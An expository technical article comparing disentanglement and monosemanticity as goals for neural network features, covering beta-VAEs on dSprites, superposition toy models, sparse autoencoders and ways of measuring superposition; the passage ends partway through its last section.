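# Disentanglement and monosemanticity as goals for interpretable neural features

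## Two ideas of what it means to separate features

Disentanglement and monosemanticity are two goals for the internal representations of neural networks. Under both, each part of a representation should stand for one thing, so that a person can read off what the network has detected in an input. Disentanglement comes from representation learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with turning raw data into useful variables. Monosemanticity comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by analyzing their internal workings. Researchers who work on disentanglement usually have in mind a few variables that they could list in advance, while those who work on monosemanticity expect a very large number of features that nobody has listed. Some authors nevertheless treat the two goals as the same.

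### Vectors, directions and two examples

A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. The vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis per number. Any weighted combination of the numbers defines a direction in that space. A neuron is a direction along one of these axes, though researchers usually keep the word for layers whose architecture makes the axes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each number separately.

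Features need not lie along the coordinate axes. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", so there is something like a gender direction, but no single coordinate has to hold gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, explains why. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and the weights that come next by its inverse, the network computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate means something different. Such a representation has no privileged basis, which means that no set of axes is more meaningful than any other. It makes sense to ask what a single neuron means only when a nonlinear function, applied to each coordinate separately, breaks this symmetry.

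Two kinds of data serve as examples throughout. The first is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of small pictures released as a test for learning methods. Each picture shows one white shape, which a program drew from five variables: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 pictures. Variables like these, which belong to the process that produced the data, are called factors of variation. All five are dense, meaning each has a value in every picture.

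The other example is web text. A passage may be about the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, a bug in some code or any of thousands of other topics, but it touches only a few of them. These properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million candidate features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but even without those, the average share active on a token was below one in 39,000.

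A factor belongs to the data, while a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers suppose that the network usually represents a feature as a direction in activation space. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus whatever else is present. Elhage and colleagues concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find. Their working definition is a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own. A concept is a property that a person can name, and a network may well have features that match no existing concept. A latent is one unit of a learned code, such as the code that a second network produces when researchers train it to re-describe pictures or activation vectors.

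### Disentanglement before it meant a few variables

The goal of disentanglement goes back to *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. In their account, the causes of an observation reach the observer mixed together. Light sources, object shapes and surface materials jointly determine every pixel of a photograph, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. A good representation would separate these causes. The authors had some reason to think a program could learn to do this from unlabelled data, because the factors tend to vary independently and only a few of them change from one moment to the next.

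They distinguished this from an older goal, invariance. An invariant feature ignores some kind of variation. A standard way to build one is pooling, where a network takes the outputs of the same detector at neighbouring places and keeps only, say, the largest, so that the result stays the same when the object shifts a little. This discards the object's exact position. In the review's example of a video of people, features that identify a person whatever the pose discard the pose, so they can't be used to tell which way the person was facing. A disentangled representation keeps identity, action and pose, and represents them separately.

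Given a dSprites picture of a heart, a perfectly invariant shape detector would output only "heart", while a disentangled code would represent all five factors. A code can also keep all of this information and still be entangled. For example, if one latent holds the sum of the shape's two position coordinates and another holds their difference, the two latents together determine the position, but neither alone gives the vertical position.

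Because it is hard to know in advance which factors will matter for later tasks, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the most robust policy is to "disentangle as many factors as possible" while losing as little information as is practical. They don't assume that the factors are few. One assumption they say a learning program might make about the world is sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the possible factors are relevant to any given observation. This describes the web text but not the dSprites pictures. They suggest expressing sparsity with features that are often zero, an idea they credit to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work and return to in their conclusion.

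The review differs from later work in two other ways. It predicts that some factors will need a group of numbers, such as an object's three coordinates, which conflicts with the demand that each factor have exactly one latent. It also expresses doubt that features that add together could ever be enough, because adding "shift to the left" to a pattern does not produce the shifted pattern. Mechanistic interpretability has since relied heavily on the assumption that features add together, though the sums it uses produce activation vectors, not pictures.

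The restriction to a few dense factors came later, with the models and benchmarks. According to Elhage and colleagues, much of the literature is about whether one can train a generative model (a network that learns to produce data like its training examples) so that each latent lines up with one of the major variables a person would use to describe the scene, such as rotation or lighting. Researchers in early projects often knew those variables in advance, and fully unsupervised projects started to appear around 2016. The best-known model of this type, the variational autoencoder, compresses each input into a short list of latents and rebuilds it from them, which limits how many factors it can represent.

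The test data favored the same idea. Matthey and colleagues call dSprites a "unit test" of disentanglement. It contains every combination of factor values exactly once, so the factors are perfectly independent, and each one affects every image. Because no factor is ever absent, success on dSprites is weak evidence about how a method handles factors that are missing from most inputs, the sparse case that Bengio and colleagues also had in mind.

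### Monosemanticity began with a neuron that mixed cats and cars

The other term, monosemanticity, grew out of the finding that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to find what a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to, by starting from noise and adjusting the image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. Many neurons gave coherent results, such as one that responded to various kinds of balls, but unit 55 of layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and cars. The article concludes that neurons are not necessarily the right units of meaning. Random directions in activation space also often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

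Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to the same unit in *Zoom In* and called it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They thought it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the images that excite it contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a blend of them. A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. For example, another neuron in the same network responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, which are two views of a single concept. Olah and colleagues called a feature "pure" if it responds to only one underlying variable.

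They worried about this because they wanted to read algorithms off the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection is in effect 25 connections that can't be considered individually. One clue to the cause was that a layer of the network contained a clean car detector, and the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. They also wrote that resolving polysemantic neurons is essentially the problem of disentangling representations, except that work in that older field tended to concentrate on known features in generative models.

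Elhage and colleagues used "monosemantic" for a neuron that responds to a single feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, put the word in a title and, more importantly, stopped asking it of neurons. They studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Instead of hoping for better neurons, they rewrote each activation vector x as an approximate sum,

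x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in activation space and each f(x) says how strongly that direction is present. Most of the strengths are zero for any given input. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active latents out of a large dictionary, and the dictionary that the team examined most closely had 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. A code with more latents than the activation vector has dimensions is overcomplete.

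One of the features it found fires on "pone", the abbreviation of the journal PLOS ONE in citation links, and predicts the full stop that follows. The feature is active on 0.02% of tokens, and anyone listing the factors of web text in advance would be very unlikely to include it.

Templeton and colleagues count it as an advantage of dictionary learning that researchers don't have to list the variables in advance. Work on the board game Othello shows how such a list can mislead. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello moves and looked inside it for features of the form "black has a piece here". Their evidence suggested that the network did not represent the board as directions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions that tracked the pieces of the player to move and those of the opponent, so the first team had been looking for the wrong variables. A learned dictionary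 avoids the need for a list, but someone has to work out afterwards what each latent means.

### How Anthropic's researchers draw the line

The Anthropic papers contrast their project with disentanglement in two ways. The simpler contrast is in the number of features. Templeton and colleagues write that researchers working on dictionaries and superposition assume more features than the representation has dimensions, whereas disentanglement researchers generally assume as many features as dimensions, or fewer. Bricken and colleagues had said much the same a year earlier.

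This seems a fair account of what disentanglement researchers mostly did, but as a definition it does not fit Bengio and colleagues, who set no upper limit on the number of factors. The number still matters. Five directions can all be at right angles in a ten-dimensional space, and then changing one factor does not affect the readings of the other four. A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so 4,096 features must overlap, and separating them cannot mean that changing one leaves the readings of all the others unchanged.

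Elhage and colleagues instead distinguish the two problems by whether the representation already has a privileged basis. They point out that the latent space of a typical generative model has no preferred axes, so it can encode a shape's horizontal and vertical positions as their sum and difference. Disentanglement research tries to impose a privileged basis on such a space. A layer of neurons already has one, and many of its neurons do respond to a single clean feature. That makes the polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, an anomaly that the superposition hypothesis tries to explain.

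This contrast fits the vision neurons studied in 2020 better than it fits later work. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can also occur where no basis is privileged, as in word embeddings. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude's residual stream (the running sum of the outputs of earlier layers) rather than on neurons, so there was no neuron basis whose failure they had to explain.

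Elhage and colleagues briefly raise a point that is probably more fundamental than either contrast. Disentanglement research often assumes that a small number of important variables, such as an object's orientation, explain the data. But many features that are each rare and unimportant on their own might matter a great deal together. Elhage and colleagues suspect that generative models would store such features in superposition too, and that this may be a major reason why disentangling them has been difficult. They had not tested the idea on generative models.

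### One word with two uses

Recent authors often ignore the distinction. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines disentanglement as converting a polysemantic signal into monosemantic components, and files sparse autoencoders under "representation disentanglement". *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) likewise describes the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders as "more disentangled" and treats single-concept features as the mark of monosemanticity. This usage is partly justified, since the aim Bengio and colleagues set out in 2012 was broad enough to cover both projects. But treating the two terms as equivalent makes it hard to say that a code has one property and lacks the other.

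In what follows, "disentangled" describes a code in which each latent follows one factor and, in a stricter sense, each factor also has only one latent. "Monosemantic" describes a single unit, either a neuron or a latent, that responds to one concept. For example, a latent that fires only for hearts in the upper left corner of a dSprites picture is monosemantic because a person can say in a few words what activates it, but it is not disentangled because its value depends on the shape and both coordinates.

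## How a variational autoencoder separates a few dense factors

The best-known method for learning a disentangled code is the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with one extra setting. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) presented it in *β-VAE* as a way to find the factors behind a set of images without labels, and measured its success on the dSprites images.

### From picture to noisy code and back

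A β-VAE consists of two networks that train together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent j. The program then samples the latent's value as zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is noise drawn afresh each time from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The decoder has to rebuild the picture from these values alone. Because of the noise, it can't determine μⱼ more precisely than σⱼ allows.

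Training adjusts both networks to maximize, on average over the pictures,

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is for reconstruction. It is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, averaged over the noise. In the second term, q(z|x) is the cloud of latent values that the encoder produces for the picture x, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution in which every latent is an independent standard normal. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior. Here it equals

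½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture adds nothing to the KL term, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. If the encoder sets μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 instead, the latent adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats each latent as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on how much information the channels carry per picture.

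With β = 1 this is an ordinary variational autoencoder. A larger β increases the penalty on each nat, so training widens the noise or pulls the means together until the code distributions of different pictures overlap. The decoder then sometimes reconstructs one picture as another. The resulting error is smallest when the two pictures look alike, so training places similar pictures next to each other in the code. Burgess and colleagues showed this with images of a blurry blob that varied only in its two coordinates. At β = 1 the network spread the coordinates over four latents, and a small change to a latent sometimes made the blob jump. At β = 150 it used two latents and the blob moved smoothly.

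### Why the latents line up with the factors

None of this explains why size should get one latent and rotation another, since a smooth code can still mix the two. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating the whole latent space leaves the value of the idealized objective unchanged if the decoder undoes the rotation. The idealized objective therefore doesn't favor separating the two factors over mixing them.

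A simplification that almost everyone makes when implementing the model breaks the tie. The encoder outputs one σ per latent, and the noise in different latents is independent, so the cloud can stretch along the latent axes but not diagonally. In technical terms, the posterior q(z|x) has a diagonal covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues assume that people adopted the simplification for computational convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident".

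Their worked example is a decoder with two latents, a and b, and three outputs: 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in a disturbs the outputs much more than noise in b does, and the expected squared error is 50σₐ² + 3σ_b². The KL term in effect fixes the product of the two σ's, so the error is lowest when a is precise and b is noisy. That minimum is 24.5, in units that depend on the fixed product. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, both matter about equally, with coefficients of 30.5 and 22.5. Making one noisier than the other then helps little, and the lowest possible error is 52.4. Training therefore favours axes whose effects on the outputs are as unequal as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variance in data, chooses its axes in much the same way.

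To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues built a β-VAE whose encoder could use a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one. On dSprites, its disentanglement score was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the standard β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder without noise. This is good evidence that the diagonal restriction matters, although 0.33 is not a high score and it varied a lot between runs.

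The explanation also requires the factors to differ in how much they contribute to the picture. Burgess and colleagues measured this with a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors and learned how precisely to transmit each one under a limit on total information. Below 5 nats it transmitted only position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place gets many pixels wrong. It began transmitting size at around 6 nats. The reconstructed pictures showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8.

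Horizontal and vertical position got equal shares throughout. If two latents matter equally and their effects are at right angles, rotating them into the two diagonals carries no penalty, so the argument from noise doesn't explain why the latents would align with horizontal and vertical. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found position latents that followed those two directions, and described such agreement with human intuition as very common in practice but not guaranteed.

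### Results on dSprites, and what they cost

With β = 4 and ten latents, Higgins and colleagues found one latent for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation. The two rotation latents seemed to hold the cosine and sine of the angle, so the code was disentangled in the looser sense but not in the stricter one. The model separated shape less well. A linear classifier given the latents identified the shape correctly 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

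Their main score comes from a different test. They took pairs of pictures that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the rest, averaged the absolute difference in each latent across the pairs, and used a linear classifier to identify the shared factor. It was right 99.23% of the time for the β-VAE, 61.58% for the ordinary variational autoencoder and 84.9% for PCA. The β-VAE's score is less impressive than it looks, since the test covered position, size and rotation but left out shape, and the team discarded the lower half of every method's scores because a few training runs had failed.

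Raising β makes reconstruction worse. Noisy channels lose fine detail, so the rebuilt pictures are often blurry, and factors that change only a few pixels may disappear from the code. If β is too high, the channels can carry less than the factors require, and the network mixes factors again. Burgess and colleagues avoided much of this by replacing the fixed β with a target for the KL term, which they raised from 0 to 25 nats during training. The network could then learn position first and add the other factors later, in separate latents. On a coloured version of dSprites, this separated all the factors, and the rebuilt pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

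### What the setting presumes

The derivation in Higgins and colleagues assumes at least as many latents as independent factors. Extra latents do no harm. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a model of handwritten digits that used only 8 of its 16 latents. Setting the other 8 to zero made no visible difference to the digits it generated.

The setting also assumes that the factors are dense. In dSprites, their values are finely spaced as well, because Matthey and colleagues chose the smallest steps that still changed the pixels. When Higgins and colleagues thinned out the values, disentanglement fell, and having less data did not fully explain the drop.

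Finally, somebody has to name the factors. For dSprites, whoever wrote the drawing program did this, and the classifier test can't run without those names. Burgess and colleagues also trained a model on pictures of chairs and found latents for size, viewing angle and leg style, but they noted that it was unclear what the right factors for chairs would be.

Without labels, researchers interpret a latent by traversal. They encode one picture, vary a single latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and compare the decoded images. If a heart in the picture grows and nothing else changes, the latent represents size. This works well for dense factors because they can be varied meaningfully from any starting picture, and because ten latents take only ten rows of images. A latent for a rare property would be harder to interpret this way. Varying a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent for a passage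 about tax law might produce nothing intelligible, and the negative half of the range would have no meaning if zero already meant that the bridge was absent.

### Single neurons in the macaque brain

Some evidence for this kind of code comes from neuroscience. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested whether single neurons encode the same variables as single latents. They reused recordings from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective area of the visual cortex, in two macaques viewing 2,100 photographs of faces. They then trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, with ten random starts for each of 40 values of β, and kept 51 of the most disentangled models.

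They predicted each neuron's firing rate from a model's latents, using a regression that favors solutions with few latents. Their alignment score is high if a single latent accounts for nearly all of the prediction. To set a ceiling, they ran the same test with small groups of real neurons in place of the latents, and the β-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from it (p = 0.43). Every other model scored lower, including ordinary variational autoencoders, PCA, a large face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces. Alignment also dropped sharply when the team replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, so the latents seem to match individual cells. Across all 400 models, the correlation between disentanglement and alignment was 0.96.

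The team also ran the match in reverse. They estimated each latent from its one best-matching neuron and passed the estimates to the decoder, which generated faces that were not in the training data. This took 12 neurons for the β-VAE and 27 for the ordinary variational autoencoder, and 300 human judges rated the two models' pictures about the same.

The alignment score does not account for whether one latent matches many neurons, and the latents captured only some of the ways in which faces differ. People also often disagreed about what to call the latents. When 300 people chose among 17 options for each of 11 latents, the most popular answer got 32% of the votes on average, against 12% expected by chance, with a range of 11% to 70% across latents. The photographs were also frontal and evenly lit, with no facial hair or headgear. This selection removed some properties that many faces lack,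 such as beards, while keeping those that every face has, such as age and length. The study is therefore weak evidence about how neurons represent sparse features. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) have since used a disentangled face model to interpret human brain scans, and report that raters could interpret most of its latents.

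### Robots and diffusion models

Disentangling is still an active field, though the β-VAE is now mostly a component or a baseline. One recent use is in latent action models for robotics, which learn from video without recorded actions. Such a model infers a code for what changed between two frames and uses it to predict the later frame. The code is usually a single unstructured vector that mixes camera motion with object movement. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits it into four groups of 32 numbers, each with its own noisy bottleneck, and adds penalties to separate the groups. Its β is very small, so the penalties and the grouping presumably account for most of the separation. Changing one group left the others almost unchanged, and robot policies pretrained on the code succeeded at more tasks in simulation and on real robots.

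Yang and colleagues also report a mutual information gap (a standard disentanglement score) of 0.68, compared with at most 0.37 for earlier models. This comparison seems less informative to me than the robot results, because the team treated each earlier model's code as a single block.

Disentanglement is also a problem for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a small diffusion autoencoder 25 times on computer-drawn scenes with six factors, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with similar image quality but very different degrees of disentanglement. Runs that learned to reconstruct images well early on tended to separate the factors worse, apparently because detail reached the decoder through shortcut connections that bypassed the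 code. Damping the shortcuts and restricting the noise levels early in training improved the separation. Reconstruction alone does not determine how well a model separates the factors, which is consistent with a theorem by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised disentangling needs suitable assumptions about the model and the data.

The test data have changed less than the models. In *Disentanglement in Difference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that statistically independent latents need not differ in meaning, so they instead train each latent to cause a visibly different change. They test the method on dSprites and the same six-factor scenes.

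### Thousands of rare topics

Suppose someone trained a β-VAE on a language model's activation vectors, hoping to get one latent per topic. The "pone" feature is active on 0.02% of tokens. What should its latent do on the other 99.98%?

When a rare feature is absent, the encoder could let its latent revert to pure noise, which adds nothing to the KL term, but the decoder would then receive random values that look just like a real signal. Alternatively, the encoder could hold the latent at zero with σ = 0.1, which by the formula above adds about 1.8 nats to the KL term on every token. Knowing whether such a rare feature is present provides only about 0.002 nats of information per token on average. A thousand latents of this kind would add 1,800 nats per token, whereas about 25 nats were enough to encode everything in a dSprites picture.

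According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), if a latent is noise on some inputs, the decoder tends to keep out the noise by giving that latent a weight of zero, which blocks it on all inputs. The network settles on one fixed set of active latents, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use a different set for each input. A fixed set is fine for dSprites, but with text, rare topics either share latents with other topics or drop out of the code. They are likely to drop out first because each contributes so little to the average reconstruction.

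Lu and colleagues propose a small fix, multiplying each latent by 1 − σ before it reaches the decoder. A latent that is pure noise has σ near 1, so the decoder receives roughly zero, while a precise latent passes through almost unchanged. They report sparser codes than with ordinary variational or sparse autoencoders, without worse reconstruction, including on language model activations. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies another hybrid, which combines noisy latents with a rule that keeps only a fixed number active on each input.

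## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A β-VAE has little room for thousands of rare features, yet the layers of a language model seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, which causes some confusion between them. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, where they knew every feature in advance, and showed that superposition can happen.

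### The toy model

The network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it to a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so h is a weighted sum of directions, as before. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the directions have length 1, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they are at right angles.

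In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The error is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real network would gain from representing that feature.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, much as PCA would. With sparser inputs, it stored more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at high sparsity no feature had a dimension to itself. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features.

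The simplest case shows why the ReLU matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through two features that share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and recovers the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, when they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other has an expected squared error of p, so sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is 50 times smaller.

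Without the ReLU, no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect a feature) is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing.

### Sharp transitions

Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second was relative to the first. The second feature could go unrepresented, take the whole dimension or share it with the first, and the outcome often changed abruptly as sparsity and relative importance varied. Each arrangement has its own error curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross.

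With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature rarer gradually deformed the pentagon. Once that feature was more than about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two pairs of opposite directions.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the two-feature case without biases and found that one of the transitions is smooth rather than sharp. McGrath also found another arrangement, which occurs when both features are dense and important. In this arrangement, the features have nearly the same direction and the network stores roughly their sum.

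These networks have no privileged basis, so they can't be used to explain why some neurons are monosemantic and others polysemantic. To study this, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the middle layer and trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. With dense inputs, each neuron responded to a single feature. When each feature was active 10% of the time, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. At sparsity levels in between, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, as in the image network with the cat and car unit.

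### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Its five features, A to E, have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. The cosine of 72° is 0.309 and the cosine of 144° is −0.809. Every bias is −0.309. The "reading" below is the dot product before the bias and the ReLU.

| Feature | Angle | Reading if only A is active | Output | Reading if A and C are active | Output |
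|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| E | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

If only A is active, its neighbours B and E each get a false reading of 0.309. This is called interference, and here the bias cancels it exactly. The ReLU sets the negative readings of C and D to zero. Only A remains in the output, although at 0.691 instead of 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate by lengthening the directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, A comes out at 1 and the others at zero. A lone feature with a value below 0.309 still comes out at zero.

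If A and C are both active at full strength, the network misses both and outputs B instead. A and C each lower the other's reading to 0.191, and the bias removes what is left. B lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, so it fires although it is absent. A better decoder would not help, because A and C add up to exactly the vector that B alone would produce at strength 0.618. When two neighbouring features such as A and B are active together, however, the network recovers both at full strength.

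The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more active features, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

### How many features fit

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a general limit. Suppose that at most k of n features are nonzero on any input. In several standard settings, a method can recover all n values from m numbers if and only if

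m = Ω(k log(n/k)),

which means that m must be at least some constant times k log(n/k). The bound counts dimensions. It depends mostly on k, the number of features active at once, while n, the number of possible features, enters only through a logarithm. As a rough illustration, the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. If its latents were the model's features, k log(n/k) would be about 3,500, using natural logarithms and ignoring the unknown constant.

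For a fixed k, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues point out that k is not fixed in their model. If every feature is active with probability 1 − S, adding features also adds active ones, and the bound becomes m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to m, at a rate that depends on sparsity. Again ignoring the constant, the rate is about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time.

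Compressed sensing algorithms solve an optimization problem for each input, which is much more than one layer of a network can do. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the compressed sensing bound as an upper limit on superposition in their model. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². A smaller width is enough if the readout only has to be accurate on average over the combinations that occur.

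Features that outnumber the dimensions must overlap, so separating them can only mean giving them distinct directions that the network rarely confuses. The overlaps can be small. By a bound that Shi and colleagues quote, 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions must include at least one pair with a cosine of about 0.04 or more, which is an angle of just under 88 degrees. One overlap of that size hardly matters, but the interference from several adds up. Even in the best arrangement, ten other features active at full strength would typically shift the reading of a feature by about 0.13, if their overlaps have random signs.

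The neurons of such a layer therefore can't form a disentangled code in the stricter sense, but a longer code with one latent per direction could. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for those directions.

### Factored and superposed codes

People sometimes call both disentangled codes and superposed codes "distributed", because in both a network uses several units to represent one thing. Elhage and colleagues separate the two meanings with an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 article on local and distributed coding. The example has sixteen items, made from four shapes in four colours.

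A local code has sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as a red triangle. Each neuron is monosemantic, but the code is not disentangled, because recolouring the triangle switches one neuron off and another on, with no evident connection between the two. A factored code has four neurons for shape and four for colour. Recolouring the triangle doesn't change the shape neurons, so this code is disentangled in the looser sense. It uses half as many neurons as the local code, but not because of superposition.

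A binary code can represent 16 items with four neurons by giving each item a four-digit binary number, since 2⁴ = 16. This corresponds to superposition, because there are more items than neurons. Each neuron is active for eight items, which need not have anything in common.

The codes also differ in how they represent two items at once. The local code activates two neurons. In the binary code, the combined pattern may match some third item, much as A and C together looked like B. In the factored code, a red triangle and a blue square activate "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square", but the code doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and separating the factors does not solve it.

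### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must contain polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can have other causes. One is rotation, as in the dSprites code that holds the sum and the difference of two coordinates. Each unit responds to both coordinates, but their directions are still perpendicular, so reversing the rotation fully recovers both coordinates. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this the trivial scenario. They also list training noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons and so encourages the network to spread each feature over several neurons.

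Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) trained a network much like the toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on total activation that pushed each feature toward a single neuron. Each feature usually ends up on the neuron that happened to match it best at the start of training. Sometimes one neuron is the best match for two features, say dogs and airplanes. If its weights for them have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output can keep them separate, and training leaves both features on that neuron.

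Lecomte and colleagues predicted that a network with n features and m neurons would have about n²/4m polysemantic neurons, and their experimental results matched this. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and about four in a network of 4,096. Having as many neurons as features therefore doesn't remove this kind of polysemanticity, which persists until there are roughly n² neurons.

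The result may depend on the training data, which never contained two features at once. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall a great deal, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not yet measured the effect.

According to *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), starting training with negative biases made small networks more monosemantic without increasing error, even when they had fewer neurons than features.

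In language models, some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "financial bank" may only be detecting the word "bank" before later layers determine its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that standard measurements mostly pick up shared word forms, and that only a small remainder reflects superposition.

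### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Counting polysemantic neurons is therefore not a reliable way to measure superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start instead from a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer. They add up how strongly each latent fires over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The number of effective features is

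F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

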